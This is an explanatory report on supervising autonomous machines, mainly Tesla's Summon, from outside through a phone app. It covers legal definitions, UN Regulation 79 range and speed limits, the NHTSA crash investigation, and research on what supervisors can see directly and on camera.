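# Supervising an Autonomous Machine from Outside It Through a Phone

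## What a phone supervisor does, and which machines are supervised this way

In phone supervision, a machine chooses its own actions while a person outside it uses a phone app to watch it and, if necessary, stop it. A familiar example is a car that crosses a car park with nobody in it, a feature Tesla calls Summon. The owner stands within range, opens the app and holds down a button marked "Come to Me". The car switches on its headlights, pulls out of the space and drives slowly towards the phone, steering around obstacles, while the app shows live pictures from some of its cameras. The car stops when the owner releases the button, but according to *Summon*, the chapter of Tesla's owner's manual that covers the feature, there can be a slight delay, depending on the quality of the connection between phone and car.

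The supervisor presses a hold-to-move control on the phone, and the machine moves only while it stays pressed. The supervisor does not steer or set the speed, and often has nothing to do except keep the control pressed. Tesla nonetheless makes the supervisor responsible for monitoring the car and its surroundings throughout, and for anticipating obstacles the car may not detect, such as low kerbs, hanging bicycles and anything in the blind spots near the front wings.

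### Driving, assisting and supervising

A person can call an empty car by phone without supervising it. *Remote Driving* (2022), a paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes a hire-car trial in Milton Keynes in which a customer orders a car through an app and an employee elsewhere drives it to them over a wireless link. The trial still had safety drivers on board at the time. This is remote driving, although it would look much like Summon from the pavement, because the employee does the steering, braking and accelerating while the customer only uses the phone to place the order.

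Remote assistance is a narrower job, in which the vehicle drives itself and a human helps when it meets something it cannot manage. The Law Commission repeats an example from SAE International, the engineering body whose standard J3016 supplies much of the industry's vocabulary. A vehicle stops because it has detected an object that appeared too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed. SAE (2021) also illustrates how the same manoeuvre can be either remote driving or remote assistance. A person who drives a vehicle through a passing manoeuvre from a distance is remote driving, while one who sends instructions and leaves the vehicle to pass by itself is assisting.

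Assistants usually know nothing about the scene when a call comes in. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) cites field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds when it could give no reason for the call. Such delays are tolerable because an assisted vehicle can stand still until someone answers.

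A phone supervisor gets no call for help from the machine and has to notice unprompted that something is going wrong while it is already moving. Inattention also has different consequences in each job. A remote driver who looks away for long will probably hit something, and a remote assistant who looks away leaves a vehicle waiting. A supervisor who looks away with a thumb still on the button will usually see the car arrive safely, and so learns nothing about the lapse.

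Official definitions mostly treat supervision as a form of driving. In one example in SAE's standard, a person gets out of a car and uses a key fob to park it. The car steers itself into the space, and the person releases the button when a dog walks into its path. SAE calls this person a remote driver. The Law Commission likewise counts someone as a driver if the vehicle needs their monitoring to be safe and they are there to brake if necessary, even if they never touch the controls during a trip. A nervous passenger who scans the road and screams at hazards is not driving, because the car would be safe without the screaming.

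BSI (2023), the British standards body, adopted much of this wording but applied "remote driving" only beyond line of sight. Line of sight means an unobstructed view of the machine with the supervisor's own eyes. The Law Commission gives the example of a person who follows a delivery pod in another vehicle and can see its back and sides directly, but can see the road ahead of it only through a camera. The Commission counts this as beyond line of sight because the person depends on the link for something crucial. By that reasoning, an owner who can see the back of a summoned car but relies on the phone to see what is in front of it is also beyond line of sight.

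*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) offers a more technical test of whether a person is driving or assisting. It divides the vehicle's processing into sensing, planning and acting. Human input to sensing or planning is assistance, and input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. Releasing a stop button would therefore be driving if it worked the brakes directly, but assistance if it asked the software to stop the car. The supervisor cannot tell which from the outside, although a request to the software may take effect later than a direct brake command would. The paper also reports a term from earlier work, "remote intervention", for actions such as releasing a vehicle to continue or ordering a safe stop. This is the closest existing name for what a phone supervisor does by hand, but it leaves out watching,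 which takes up nearly all of the supervisor's time.

Shi and colleagues argue that people monitor effectively only when they know what they must detect and react to, so they do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation. A phone supervisor therefore needs a more specific instruction than "keep an eye on it."

### Level 2, seen from outside the car

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, "Partial Driving Automation", the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises throughout. Tesla described Summon to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as a short-distance Level 2 system that the user controls from a phone, according to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026).

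The label fits how the work is divided between person and machine, but not the controls the person has. SAE's chart of the levels, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), requires "the human in the driver's seat" at Level 2 to supervise constantly and to steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety. The phone supervisor is not in the seat and can do only part of this. They can stop the car and, in one mode, move its destination on a map. They cannot swerve, or drive the car out of the way if it has stopped in the path of a reversing lorry.

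### From hazard to standstill

Between the moment something goes wrong and the moment the machine is at rest, a chain of events has to run to its end. For a summoned car it goes like this:

1. A hazard appears. A van begins to reverse, a child steps out between parked cars, or the car itself turns towards a post that its software has not detected.
2. The hazard comes into the supervisor's direct view, or a camera on the car picks it up. In the camera's case the car encodes the picture, a network carries it, and the phone decodes and displays it, so the supervisor is looking at the recent past.
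3. The supervisor notices it. This depends on where they are looking, since eyes on the screen miss the car park and eyes on the car park miss the screen.
4. The supervisor works out what it means, including whether the car is about to deal with it unaided.
5. The supervisor decides to stop the car. Because the car copes with most obstacles by itself, there is always some reason to wait a little longer.
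6. The supervisor releases the button or, on machines with a different control, taps "stop".
7. The command travels from the phone to the car.
8. The car brakes and comes to rest, some distance further on.

Most of this chain also applies to a driver in the seat, except for sending the picture to the phone in step 2 and sending the command to the machine in step 7. Each of these adds link delay, the time a picture takes to reach the phone or a command takes to reach the machine. A supervisor who watches the car directly avoids the picture delay but still has the command delay. The connection can also fail completely, which is called link loss. Summon cancels the trip if the phone goes to sleep or loses contact with the car.

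The whole chain has to fit inside the time budget, which is the time between a hazard becoming visible and the last moment at which a stop command would prevent harm. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), which opened the regulator's investigation, cites several alleged crashes in which the user had too little time to react, whether by watching the car or by letting go of the button. The agency also planned to examine how much connection delays lengthened the stopping distance. The allegations came from complaints and press reports, and an owner whose car has just crashed has a motive to blame a lack of time. Still, the complaint is physically plausible, even at low speed, if the car starts a metre from a bollard.

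### What the supervisor can know

Steps 3 and 4 are mental, and researchers study them as situation awareness. The standard account, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels (unrelated to SAE's), and Mutzenich and colleagues apply it to remote operators. Perception, the lowest level, is noticing what is around the machine, such as a short bollard behind the car. Comprehension is understanding what this means, in this case that the car is reversing towards the bollard and has not slowed. Projection is foreseeing what will happen next, which is that the bumper will reach the bollard in about two seconds unless the supervisor releases the button.

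The higher levels take longer to reach. In one experiment that Mutzenich and colleagues describe, people watching video of a three-lane road needed between 7 and 20 seconds to reproduce the layout of the traffic, but 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. A car park is slower and simpler than a motorway, so these times don't apply to it directly, but people there probably also take in the layout before the relative speeds. This may help explain why, according to NHTSA's closing summary, incidents typically came early in a Summon session, when the car is closest to its neighbours and the supervisor has had the least time to take in the scene.

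The supervisor also has less information than a driver to build this awareness from. A driver feels the car begin to roll, hears a shout or a scrape beside the door, and checks three mirrors. A supervisor forty metres away feels none of the car's motion, mainly hears the sounds around them, and sees only one side of the car. The phone's picture is a weak substitute for seeing the other sides. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that a forward camera view loses image quality and motion parallax (the shift of near things against far ones as the viewpoint moves), and with them some of the cues people use to judge depth. NHTSA found that app users in the incidents it reviewed did not have a complete 360-degree view, which made it hard to tell whether an impact was coming when the car reversed close to an obstacle or a kerb.

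A person standing near the right corner of the car can see a kerb that the bodywork would hide from the driver's seat, and cameras can show things that a human in the car would overlook. But a supervisor may not act on what the screen shows. In two crashes that NHTSA examined, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras, the obstruction was visible in the app's video, and neither user commanded a stop. NHTSA's summary does not establish whether they were looking elsewhere or saw a white smear and did not realize the cameras were blocked. Inattention would call for a way to keep the supervisor's attention, while a misread image would call for a plain warning that the car cannot see.

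### Phone-moved cars since 2016

Tesla announced the first Summon on 10 January 2016, in a post reproduced in InsideEVs' *Tesla Model S Gets Software Update 7.1*. The owner got out at home, and the car opened the garage door, drove in, parked and shut itself down. In the morning it came out again. The owner did not have to keep a finger on the button. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, objected that a person who dropped the key fob would have no immediate way to stop the car, and asked for the kind of "dead-man's" switch that lawnmowers have. BMW's remote parking in Europe already worked that way. Tesla changed the software within weeks, on 10 February, judging by the date of Korosec (2016), *Tesla Adds Another Layer of Safety to Its Driverless Parking Tech*. According to the release notes that Electrek published, press-and-hold became the default, but owners could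 switch it off for "more convenient" ways to park. Tesla's manual now lists the setting as always enabled.

Smart Summon, which could steer a car around obstacles as it crossed a car park, was part of the software that Tesla announced on 26 September 2019 in *Introducing Software Version 10.0*. Elon Musk reported more than 550,000 uses in the first few days, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Dial ‘M’ for Mobility*, and owners were soon posting videos of damaged bumpers. California's motor-vehicle department decided that the feature was not autonomous technology, because a person was operating the car.

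Tesla later withdrew Smart Summon and in September 2024 released Actually Smart Summon. Dnistran (2024), in *Tesla ‘Actually Smart Summon’ Real-World Test*, reported that the new version used cameras instead of ultrasonic sensors, kept to 6 miles per hour and put a live video feed in the app. The feed changed the supervisor's job more than the new sensors did. Owners using Smart Summon had relied mainly on watching the car itself. The feed gave them a second source of information and a temptation to supervise from places where they couldn't see the car directly. NHTSA opened its investigation in January 2025 and closed it in April 2026, after Tesla had issued six software updates. Almost all the reported crashes had caused only minor property damage.

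### Other machines under the same arrangement

Cars are the best documented case, but phone supervision is spreading to very different machines. A camera drone can fly a planned route or follow a moving person while its remote pilot, the person legally in charge of the flight, watches through an app. A driverless tractor can work a field while the farmer checks on it from the yard. The Law Commission noted in 2022 that British farms were increasingly using remotely operated vehicles. A software agent, a program that does tasks such as editing files or sending payments, can notify its user's phone and wait for a tap before it acts.

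Whether a person with a phone is an adequate safeguard for any of these machines depends on what the supervisor can know about the machine and its surroundings, whether there is time to act on that knowledge, and who answers for the result.

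## Limits to set before the machine moves: distance, place and speed

Before a supervised car moves, someone has already decided how fast it may go, how far it may travel, where it may operate and how far away the person with the phone may stand. When software enforces these limits, they hold even if the supervisor's attention wanders. The most detailed limits for cars are in UN Regulation No. 79, a rule on steering equipment that 51 contracting parties apply. A manufacturer must show an approval authority that each new model meets it. In the regulation, parking with the driver outside the car is called remote controlled parking (RCP), and the supervisor is called "the driver".

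*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out the provisions for remote controlled parking (RCP) in full. UNECE publishes this consolidated text for convenience, and the legally binding wording is in the amending documents. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reproduces an earlier version with the same definitions of RCP and its range. The RCP provisions have changed several times since 2018, so anyone citing the rule will need to check which series of amendments applies.

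### What UN Regulation 79 requires

UNECE mostly lists its requirements without giving reasons, so a reader has to infer the purposes from what the requirements do.

The system may operate only up to 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h. At 10 km/h, a car covers about 2.8 m every second. The cap limits the force of a collision and how far the car travels while the supervisor reacts. Smart Summon's reported top speed of 6 miles per hour (9.7 km/h) is just under the cap.

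If the system controls the accelerator or brakes, the car must also detect obstacles such as vehicles and pedestrians in its manoeuvring area, and stop immediately to avoid hitting them. The supervisor is therefore a second safeguard behind the car's own sensors. In 2018 there was no uniform test for this detection, so the manufacturer gave its own evidence to a technical service, the body that carries out approval tests, and the two had to agree that it was enough. One approved car might therefore stop for a low kerb or a shopping trolley when another would not.

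Carmakers have since asked for an exemption from obstacle detection for low-speed manoeuvres off-road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, part of an online record of proposed changes to the regulation, their draft allowed this only up to 5 km/h and with a driver belted into the seat, so obstacle detection would still be required when the driver is outside.

The hold-to-move control follows from a rule that the supervisor must operate the remote control continuously throughout the manoeuvre. The car therefore stops if the supervisor drops the phone or faints. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) lists as adopted an amendment that also lets the driver's own continuous movement replace the button.

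The phone may start the manoeuvre, but it may not directly influence the steering angle, acceleration or deceleration. One likely purpose is to spare people from steering a car they can see only partly, over a link with a delay. UNECE's introduction to the regulation also mentions concerns about who has primary control when a vehicle is steered by signals from outside it, and about the lack of internationally agreed protocols for sending the data. Governments have disagreed about how strict to be. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed rules for "remote control manoeuvring" in 2019 on the grounds that such systems were already on vehicles but unregulated. Germany suggested a sentence forbidding them in passenger cars and light vans.

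Under a literal reading of the ban on influencing deceleration, a supervisor could stop the car by letting go but could not slow it down to pass a pram. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the contracting parties voted 34 to 0 to let the supervisor slow or stop the manoeuvre sooner than the system intends. The supervisor still may not steer the car or speed it up.

The car must stop immediately in any of these cases:

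- The supervisor stops operating the control.
- The signal between the control and the car fails.
- The distance between them exceeds the system's specified range.
- Somebody opens a door or the boot.

The first three are signs that supervision may have ended, and the fourth suggests that somebody is getting in or out. These UNECE provisions do not define "immediately" in seconds or metres. Type approval alone therefore does not supply a figure, and anyone judging whether a particular car stops soon enough needs a measurement or a figure from the manufacturer.

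Smaller provisions make up for having no one in the driver's seat. Whenever the car stops during the manoeuvre, it must not roll away, and its parking brake must engage once it has parked and switched off. The remote control must show a visual signal when the system starts and when it gives up control. The manufacturer must explain to the authorities how it prevents unauthorised people from activating the system.

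Finally, the range may not exceed 6 m. UNECE defines it as the distance from the nearest point of the car to the remote control device. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts at a May 2026 meeting of GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, recalled that the drafters began with line of sight and translated it into a maximum distance.

Distance is a rough substitute for line of sight. A 6 m limit allows a supervisor to stand 5 m from the car behind a parked van, but not 12 m away across open tarmac, where they could see far more. The limit is measured from the motor vehicle, so it is also too short for a driver who wants to watch from behind a towed caravan, which is often the best place to stand when reversing one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2024) describes an amendment that clarified the provisions for vehicles towing trailers.

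### The same Summon feature in the United States and Ireland

Tesla's manuals show the regulation's effect most clearly. The Irish manual for the Model 3 gives a range of 6 m, the same as the UN limit, while the US manual for the Model S allows about fourteen times as much. The figures below come from these two manuals, which otherwise describe the feature in nearly identical words.

| Limit | US manual | Irish manual |
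|---|---|---|
| Distance between phone and car | 85 m | 6 m |
| Reduced speed | 5 km/h beyond 85 m | 1 km/h on approaching 6 m |
| Pause | Beyond 100 m | None |
| Session ends | Beyond 105 m | Just before 6 m |
| Total travel in a session | 475 m | 20 m |
| Duration of a session | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Intended place | Private car parks and driveways | Private car parks and driveways |

A circle with an 85 m radius around the supervisor covers about 200 times the area of a 6 m one. At 85 m, an American owner can call a car from the far side of a supermarket car park, whereas at 6 m, "Come to Me" in Ireland fetches it from roughly the next bay. The Irish owner has to walk to move the car the full 20 m, because a car driving straight past someone standing still stays within 6 m of them for only about 17 m, which is 12 m plus its own length.

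The Irish car slows and stops before it reaches 6 m, whereas the US car slows only after it passes 85 m and can continue for another 15 m before it pauses. The 85 m limit is therefore closer to a warning than a boundary. In both countries the phone vibrates and shows a message, which matters because few people can judge 85 m by eye.

Total travel counts movement in both directions, so 2 m forward and 1 m back makes 3 m. In the US, a car must average 3.8 km/h to travel all 475 m within 7.5 minutes, and one that keeps pausing may run out of time first. In Ireland the time limit hardly matters, because even at 1 km/h a car covers 20 m in 72 seconds.

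Both manuals set the same rules on place, and software enforces only some of them. Tesla disables Actually Smart Summon on public roads. "Dumb Summon", which moves the car straight forwards or backwards, still works there, but Tesla asks owners to use it only with "extreme caution" and never to enter the roadway. Tesla also says that Summon is for "familiar and predictable" places, and urges extreme caution where people, children or animals are present. Most car parks have people in them at most times of day, so the owner has to judge when one is too busy to use Summon.

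Checking other conditions takes some knowledge of the site. Summon suits only flat or gently sloping ground. Tesla limits it to 5 km/h on gradients above 10% and says it is designed for gradients of at most 20%. Unpaved surfaces, poor mobile coverage, missing GPS data, heavy rain, snow and fog can make it malfunction or stop. The car also doesn't allow for an added roof rack or tow hitch when it steers around an obstacle. Someone who supervises cars at a fixed site can check and record most of these conditions once, then check only the weather, the crowd and the accessories before each trip.

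In its checklist, Tesla tells the owner to make sure of a clear line of sight to the car before starting, but elsewhere in the same chapter it only recommends one. The car can measure how far away the phone is, but neither manual describes a way for the car to check whether the person holding the phone can see it.

### Hong Kong's tighter limits

Hong Kong started from the UN rules and made them stricter. The Hong Kong Transport Department's *Technical Guideline for Remote Control Parking Function*, dated February 2025, accompanied a change in the law that took effect on 1 March 2025. A car there may have remote parking only if the Commissioner has approved the system, and the applicant needs a certificate from an independent body showing that the system meets Regulation 79 or an equivalent standard. The guideline keeps the UN requirements for a 6 m range, continuous activation and an immediate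 stop.

The Department adds two limits that UNECE's RCP provisions lack. The car may travel no more than 12 m, and no faster than 2 km/h, a fifth of the UN cap. At that speed the car takes about 22 seconds to cover 12 m, and if the supervisor lets go a second late, it travels about 0.6 m further, compared with 2.8 m at the UN cap. The driver must also be outside the car for the handheld device to work.

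Hong Kong requires the applicant to report software updates made after approval, with a description of the changes, a test report and the revised user instructions. This would matter for a feature like Summon, which Tesla updated six times during the American investigation, because a car that met the limits when it was approved may behave differently after an update.

Some manufacturers set tighter limits than the UN's. Kia's *Remote Operation*, an owner's manual page, gives a range of 4 m for moving a car forwards or backwards with its smart key. It warns that the detection range may vary with the surroundings.

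### China's new standard

China's mandatory standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It probably does not cover functions used with the driver outside the vehicle. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* lists the standard's categories as basic single-lane driving, basic multi-lane driving and navigation-assisted driving, none of which is parking or summoning.

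The 2025 draft also appears to assume a driver at the wheel. *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* (Ge, 2025) reports that the car would have to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, give escalating warnings if either strayed, and switch the system off for at least 30 minutes if the warnings failed. Someone supervising the car from outside could not keep their hands on the wheel. Ge also found the draft mostly consistent with the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which is separate from Regulation 79. Neither Gasgoo nor Ge states that the standard excludes remote parking, so a manufacturer selling such a feature in China should check the standard's scope clause.

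### The proposal to raise 6 m to 15 m

In 2026 two industry bodies, OICA for vehicle manufacturers and CLEPA for suppliers, asked GRVA to raise the UN range limit from 6 m to 15 m. Their main complaint was that the 6 m limit leaves a usable range of only 2 or 3 m, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the first version of the proposal. The car estimates the phone's distance by radio, and the estimate is unreliable because garages reflect and block signals and the supervisor keeps turning the phone. To be sure of never exceeding 6 m, a manufacturer has to make the car stop well before the estimate reaches that distance.

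That is a good argument for some increase, but the case for 15 m depends on whether the error is fixed or grows with distance, which measurements from real garages would settle. If a usable range of 2 to 3 m reflects a fixed margin of 3 to 4 m, a limit of 9 or 10 m would be enough to give supervisors a usable 6 m, and a limit of 15 m would give them 11 or 12 m, roughly double what the drafters intended. If the error grows in proportion to distance, only a third to a half of any limit is usable, and 15 m would give them about 5 to 7.5 m, which is close to what the drafters intended.

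The industry also argued that a longer range would reduce blind areas and spare the driver some walking. Geometry partly supports the claim about blind areas. Seen from the side at a distance of 2.5 m, a car 4.7 m long and 1.9 m wide hides a strip about 10 m long on the ground 1 m beyond its far side. From 15 m away, the hidden strip is under 6 m long. Standing further back exposes more of the area around the car, but a small child close to its far side stays hidden at either distance. The calculation also assumes that nothing else stands between the supervisor and the car, and in a car park something usually does. Norway's expert raised the issue of obstacles at the May meeting.

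The claim that longer-range systems had been in use for years "without negative feedback or identified safety threats" was less convincing. NHTSA spent more than a year investigating crashes involving one such system, the American version of Tesla's Summon. Its findings do not show that distance caused the crashes. Most incidents happened early in the trip, but at the start of a "Come to Me" trip the car is both closest to neighbouring vehicles and furthest from the supervisor, so the timing does not settle whether distance was a cause. At the May meeting, Canada's expert called for more data and commented on what to assume about misuse.

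OICA and CLEPA had also written that Canada, the United States and China set no maximum range. China's expert replied that their account was factually inaccurate for China, though the meeting's published summary doesn't describe the error. GRVA made no decision in May, but it recommended additional data and agreed to look at a revised proposal.

The industry submitted that proposal on 3 July, still asking for 15 m, and GRVA adopted it with amendments at its session of 14 to 18 September. In the discussion, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026), OICA now stressed that a longer range would make operation simpler, particularly for longer vehicles. Delegates discussed the need to distinguish between operating situations, including whether the driver has line of sight. Japan asked for continued collection of accident data on remote parking and for information on how users' behaviour changes,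 and GRVA supported the request.

The amended text goes to a vote in March 2027 at WP.29, the UN forum that adopts vehicle regulations. The limit stays at 6 m until an amendment enters into force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another supplement to Regulation 79 was adopted in March 2025 and entered into force that September. At the same pace, this change would take effect in the autumn of 2027. Annex IX of the September session report contains the amendments and is a better basis for design than the July draft. Given what the delegates discussed, the longer range may come with conditions.

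### Choosing a range

A short range keeps the supervisor close enough to see a low bollard, hear a shout and warn a pedestrian. It also lets them stop the car without a working phone, because opening a door stops the car under the UN rules and pulling a door handle cancels Summon. Somebody within 6 m of a car moving at 1 or 2 km/h could reach the handle in a few strides, though nobody should try this with a car moving at 10 km/h or from in front of it. But staying close may also put the supervisor between the car and a garage wall, or make them walk backwards while watching it. If radio error cuts the usable range to 2 m, the car may also keep stopping halfway out of its bay, where it becomes an obstacle.

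A longer range lets the supervisor stay out of the car's way and choose a better viewpoint, which helps most with long vehicles. But it also leaves more room for other vehicles and people to come between the supervisor and the car, and makes it more tempting to watch the phone's picture instead of the car. Misuse becomes easier too. Starting a car from inside a shop doorway is easier at 15 m than at 6 m, and easier still at 85 m.

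Tying the speed limit to the phone's distance would avoid some of this trade-off. Tesla already slows the car at the edge of its range in both countries, and a system could do the same much closer in. It might allow 10 km/h within 6 m of the phone and only 2 km/h between 6 and 15 m. At those limits, the car would travel a fifth as far during the same delay in the outer zone as in the inner one. This would be fairly easy to build, since the car already controls its own speed and estimates the phone's distance, although radio error would make the boundary imprecise.

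Tying the range to the supervisor's view is harder, because the car cannot check what the supervisor can see. At a fixed site, the operator can deal with this in advance by walking the route, marking a place to stand with a view of the whole route, and ruling out routes that pass behind parked vans. A supervisor at such a mark 12 m away is probably better placed than one 3 m from the car with a wall at their back. On an unfamiliar site with no marked place, a short range and Hong Kong's 2 km/h are the more cautious choice, at least until the kind of accident figures Japan requested are available.

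## Checking what the supervisor can see

The supervisor needs to know what they can see from wherever the range limit puts them. They can look directly or use the pictures on the phone, and each view misses things that the other shows. In most experiments on watching vehicles by video, participants sat at desks in front of computer screens, because the researchers were interested in remote operation centres. A supervisor with a phone in a car park probably does worse than those participants.

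### Eyes and cameras at the three levels of awareness

The supervisor can see most of the car park directly and at once, but only from one spot. Movement at the edge of their vision can draw their attention without any effort. The car's cameras travel with it and can show places the supervisor cannot see, but only in the directions the app displays and only while the supervisor is looking at the screen.

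Understanding a scene depends on context, and a person on the spot has more of it than a camera provides. They know roughly how wide the aisle is, and they can see that the hatchback opposite has a driver in it and its reversing lights on, while the camera may show it as a pale shape at the edge of the picture. But supervisors often need to know how much room is left between the back of the car and a wall, and a rear camera gives a better view of that than a person has from forty metres away.

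Projection depends on judging speeds and closing gaps, and a supervisor watching the car directly can judge movement across their line of sight much better than movement along it. A car 40 m away moving at 6 miles per hour shifts by nearly 4 degrees in one second if it crosses in front of the supervisor, but appears to widen by only about 0.2 degrees if it drives straight at them. "Come to Me" therefore gives the supervisor the worst angle for judging the car's speed, at least until it gets close. "Go to Target", which sends the car to a pin on the map, lets them stand to one side of the route.

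A camera on the car has the opposite problem. It looks along the car's path, so it shows pedestrians' sideways movement well, but a wall straight ahead or behind only grows slowly in the image as the car approaches it.

### Where the blind areas are

A car is roughly a box, so someone standing on the ground outside it can see at most two of its four sides at once. A person off the front left corner sees the front and the left side. The car hides much of what is close to its rear and right side.

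Stepping back shortens the hidden strip beyond the car, but it hardly helps the supervisor see over the roof. Suppose their eyes are 1.6 m above the ground and they stand 5 m from the side of a car 1.45 m high and 1.9 m wide. One metre beyond the car's far side, their line of sight over the roof is about 1.43 m above the ground, so the car hides anyone shorter than that who is standing there. A child 1 m tall would have to be more than 20 m beyond the car to be visible over the roof. These figures treat the car as solid. In practice, a supervisor may glimpse someone through the windows or see feet underneath, though tinted glass and low bodywork make this less likely.

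The main blind areas differ between the two views:

| Area | Supervisor's own view | Pictures on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Far side of the car | Hidden by the car | Visible if the app shows a camera facing that way |
| Low objects near a bumper | Visible from that end or from the side, hidden from the other end | May be below the picture, or very small in it |
| Beside the front wings | Visible on the near side only | In the cameras' blind spots |
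| Behind a parked van | Hidden until someone steps out | Hidden too, but the van hides a different area from the car |
| Shelves and hanging objects | Visible if the supervisor looks up | May be above the picture |

The front wings need particular care because the blind spots Tesla warns of there are outside all the existing camera feeds, so showing more of those feeds in the app would not help. Other areas are hidden only because the app leaves out some of the cameras.

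Using both views helps when the car is parked beside a van. If the car's forward cameras sit behind the windscreen, its nose has to come a metre or two out of the bay before they can see past the van. A supervisor standing in the aisle can see an approaching cyclist well before that. This matters because Tesla also warns that the car may not react to all oncoming or side traffic.

### How small the picture is

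A phone makes the scene look much smaller. For example, if the app shows one camera's picture in a window 6 cm wide and the supervisor holds the phone 35 cm from their eyes, the window fills about 10 degrees of their view (twice the arctangent of 3/35). If the camera takes in a scene 120 degrees wide, everything in the picture looks about a twelfth of the size it would from the camera's position. Checking a real app requires measuring the window and finding out how wide a scene it shows.

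A child 1 m tall, standing 5 m from the camera, fills about 11 degrees of the camera's view. On the phone, the same child is less than 6 mm tall and fills about 0.9 degrees of the supervisor's view. That is hardly more than the 0.7 degrees or so the child would fill if the supervisor saw them directly from 85 m, the full range of the American version of Summon.

The calculation assumes that the lens spreads angles evenly across the picture. A wide lens that keeps straight lines straight stretches the edges and shrinks the middle, so a child in the centre would fill only about 0.6 degrees.

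With an even spread, an object on the phone looks about as big as it would from twelve times its distance to the camera. When nothing blocks either view, the supervisor can use this ratio to choose the one in which the object looks larger. The child looks larger to the supervisor's own eyes from anywhere within about 60 m. A bollard 1 m from the rear camera looks larger on the phone once the supervisor is more than about 12 m away. Within the UN's 6 m range limit, only things within about half a metre of a camera look larger on the phone.

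Turning the phone sideways allows a window 13 cm wide, which fills about 21 degrees of the supervisor's view and reduces the shrinkage to less than sixfold. An app that splits the screen between several cameras makes each picture smaller, and in a window 3 cm wide everything shrinks about 24-fold. Putting more pictures on the same screen therefore reduces one kind of blind area but makes it harder to spot anything in the areas they show.

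A person with normal eyesight can easily see something 0.9 degrees tall if they are looking for it. Noticing a child they did not expect is harder, especially with sunlight on the screen. Movement also looks smaller on the phone. A child who walks past the camera at 1 m per second, 5 m away, crosses about 11 degrees of the camera's view each second but less than 1 degree of the supervisor's view.

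### Judging gaps with and without a camera

*Aiding Depth Perception in Initial Drone Training* (2025) reports on an experiment in which first-year university students flew a small drone towards two obstacles, 20 m and 50 m away. At a roughly random moment, a researcher told the student to stop the drone and estimate the gap between it and the obstacle. The researchers measured the true gap with a laser range finder. One group of 38 students judged the gap by eye alone. Another group of 55 could, like Summon users, look at both the machine and a live picture from its camera.

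At 20 m the camera made no detectable difference to how well people judged distance, with an average error of about 1.4 m without it and 1.5 m with it. At 50 m it cut the average error from about 5.4 m to 2.4 m. The researchers suggest that people are already good at judging distances within 20 or 30 m. If that holds for cars, a camera will not improve a supervisor's sense of distance at the UN's current 6 m range or the proposed 15 m, although it can still show them what the car hides. At 85 m it may help them both judge distance and see what the car hides.

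The averages don't show whether students overestimated or underestimated the gap, which matters for stopping. Most underestimated it, an error that makes a supervisor stop too early. Overestimating is more dangerous because it makes a supervisor stop too late. At 50 m, only 3 of the 38 students without a camera overestimated the gap, compared with 14 of the 55 who had one. So the camera improved estimates on average but made the more dangerous error more common, though those errors were probably small. In an earlier study that the paper reviews, people who judged a drone's height from a single camera's picture in a headset also consistently overestimated it, and a stereoscopic picture reduced the error.

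The students also had far more time than a supervisor does. The drone hovered while they studied the screen for 60 to 90 seconds per estimate. Nobody recorded how they divided their gaze. Their screen was part of the drone's ground control station, which for drones this small is often a phone clipped to a controller. This may therefore be the only experiment in the group with a phone-sized picture.

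### Understanding a scene from video

Other experiments gave people only video. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues asked ten British drivers to watch eight silent videos filmed from a moving car. After each one, the drivers described what was happening and what they thought would happen next. They used laptops or desktop computers because the study excluded phones and tablets.

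The drivers began predicting before they had finished understanding a scene. One described how they would slow down for a bend while still describing the bend itself. Some also reported things the video had not shown. One mentioned a car flashing its lights, and another a second roundabout. A third described indicating before passing a vehicle, which they could not have known from the video. The researchers attributed this third case to expectation, since drivers are supposed to indicate. Ten people are too few to show how often this happens. But a supervisor who has watched a car stop for pedestrians twenty times may well believe, the next time, that it is slowing down before it has started to.

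*Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) reports a larger experiment on how much people pick up. Mutzenich analysed answers from 94 drivers who watched 16 videos on desktop computers. After each video they answered one question at each level of awareness, such as what colour the traffic lights were, why the car was waiting and which way it would go next. They got only about half of the answers right. Scores fell by more than 25% when Mutzenich counted only confident correct answers, so some of the correct answers were little better than guesses.

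Mutzenich expected a small inset picture from a rear camera to help, but it lowered scores slightly. People could answer every question in the experiment from the front picture alone, so the inset could only distract them. A supervisor needs the rear picture when the car is reversing, but may be better off without it when the car is driving forwards.

The thesis also compares ways of showing the same 360-degree video. People made faster and more accurate choices with a headset than with a screen. This suggests that a wider view helps, although a headset also lets people look around by turning their heads. A phone gives a narrower view than either. Hing and colleagues, whose work the drone paper reviews, noted that pilots with a narrow camera view find it hard to know where the edges of their own aircraft are in cluttered spaces. A supervisor may have the same trouble judging where a car's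 corners are.

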